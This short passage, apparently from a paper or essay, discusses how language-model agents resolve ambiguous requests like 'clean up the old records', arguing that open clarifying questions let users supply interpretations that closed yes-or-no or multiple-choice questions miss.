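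Language models have an advantage over a fixed classifier because they can propose a new hypothesis at any time. "Clean up the old records" could mean archiving or deleting them, but it could also mean correcting errors and removing duplicates. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a method similar to REVOIR that allows only closed questions, such as yes-or-no or multiple choice, to keep the calculation manageable. But if the agent asks "Archive or delete?", the user may have to reject both options. An open question such as "What would you like me to do with them?" lets the user give an interpretation the agent missed.
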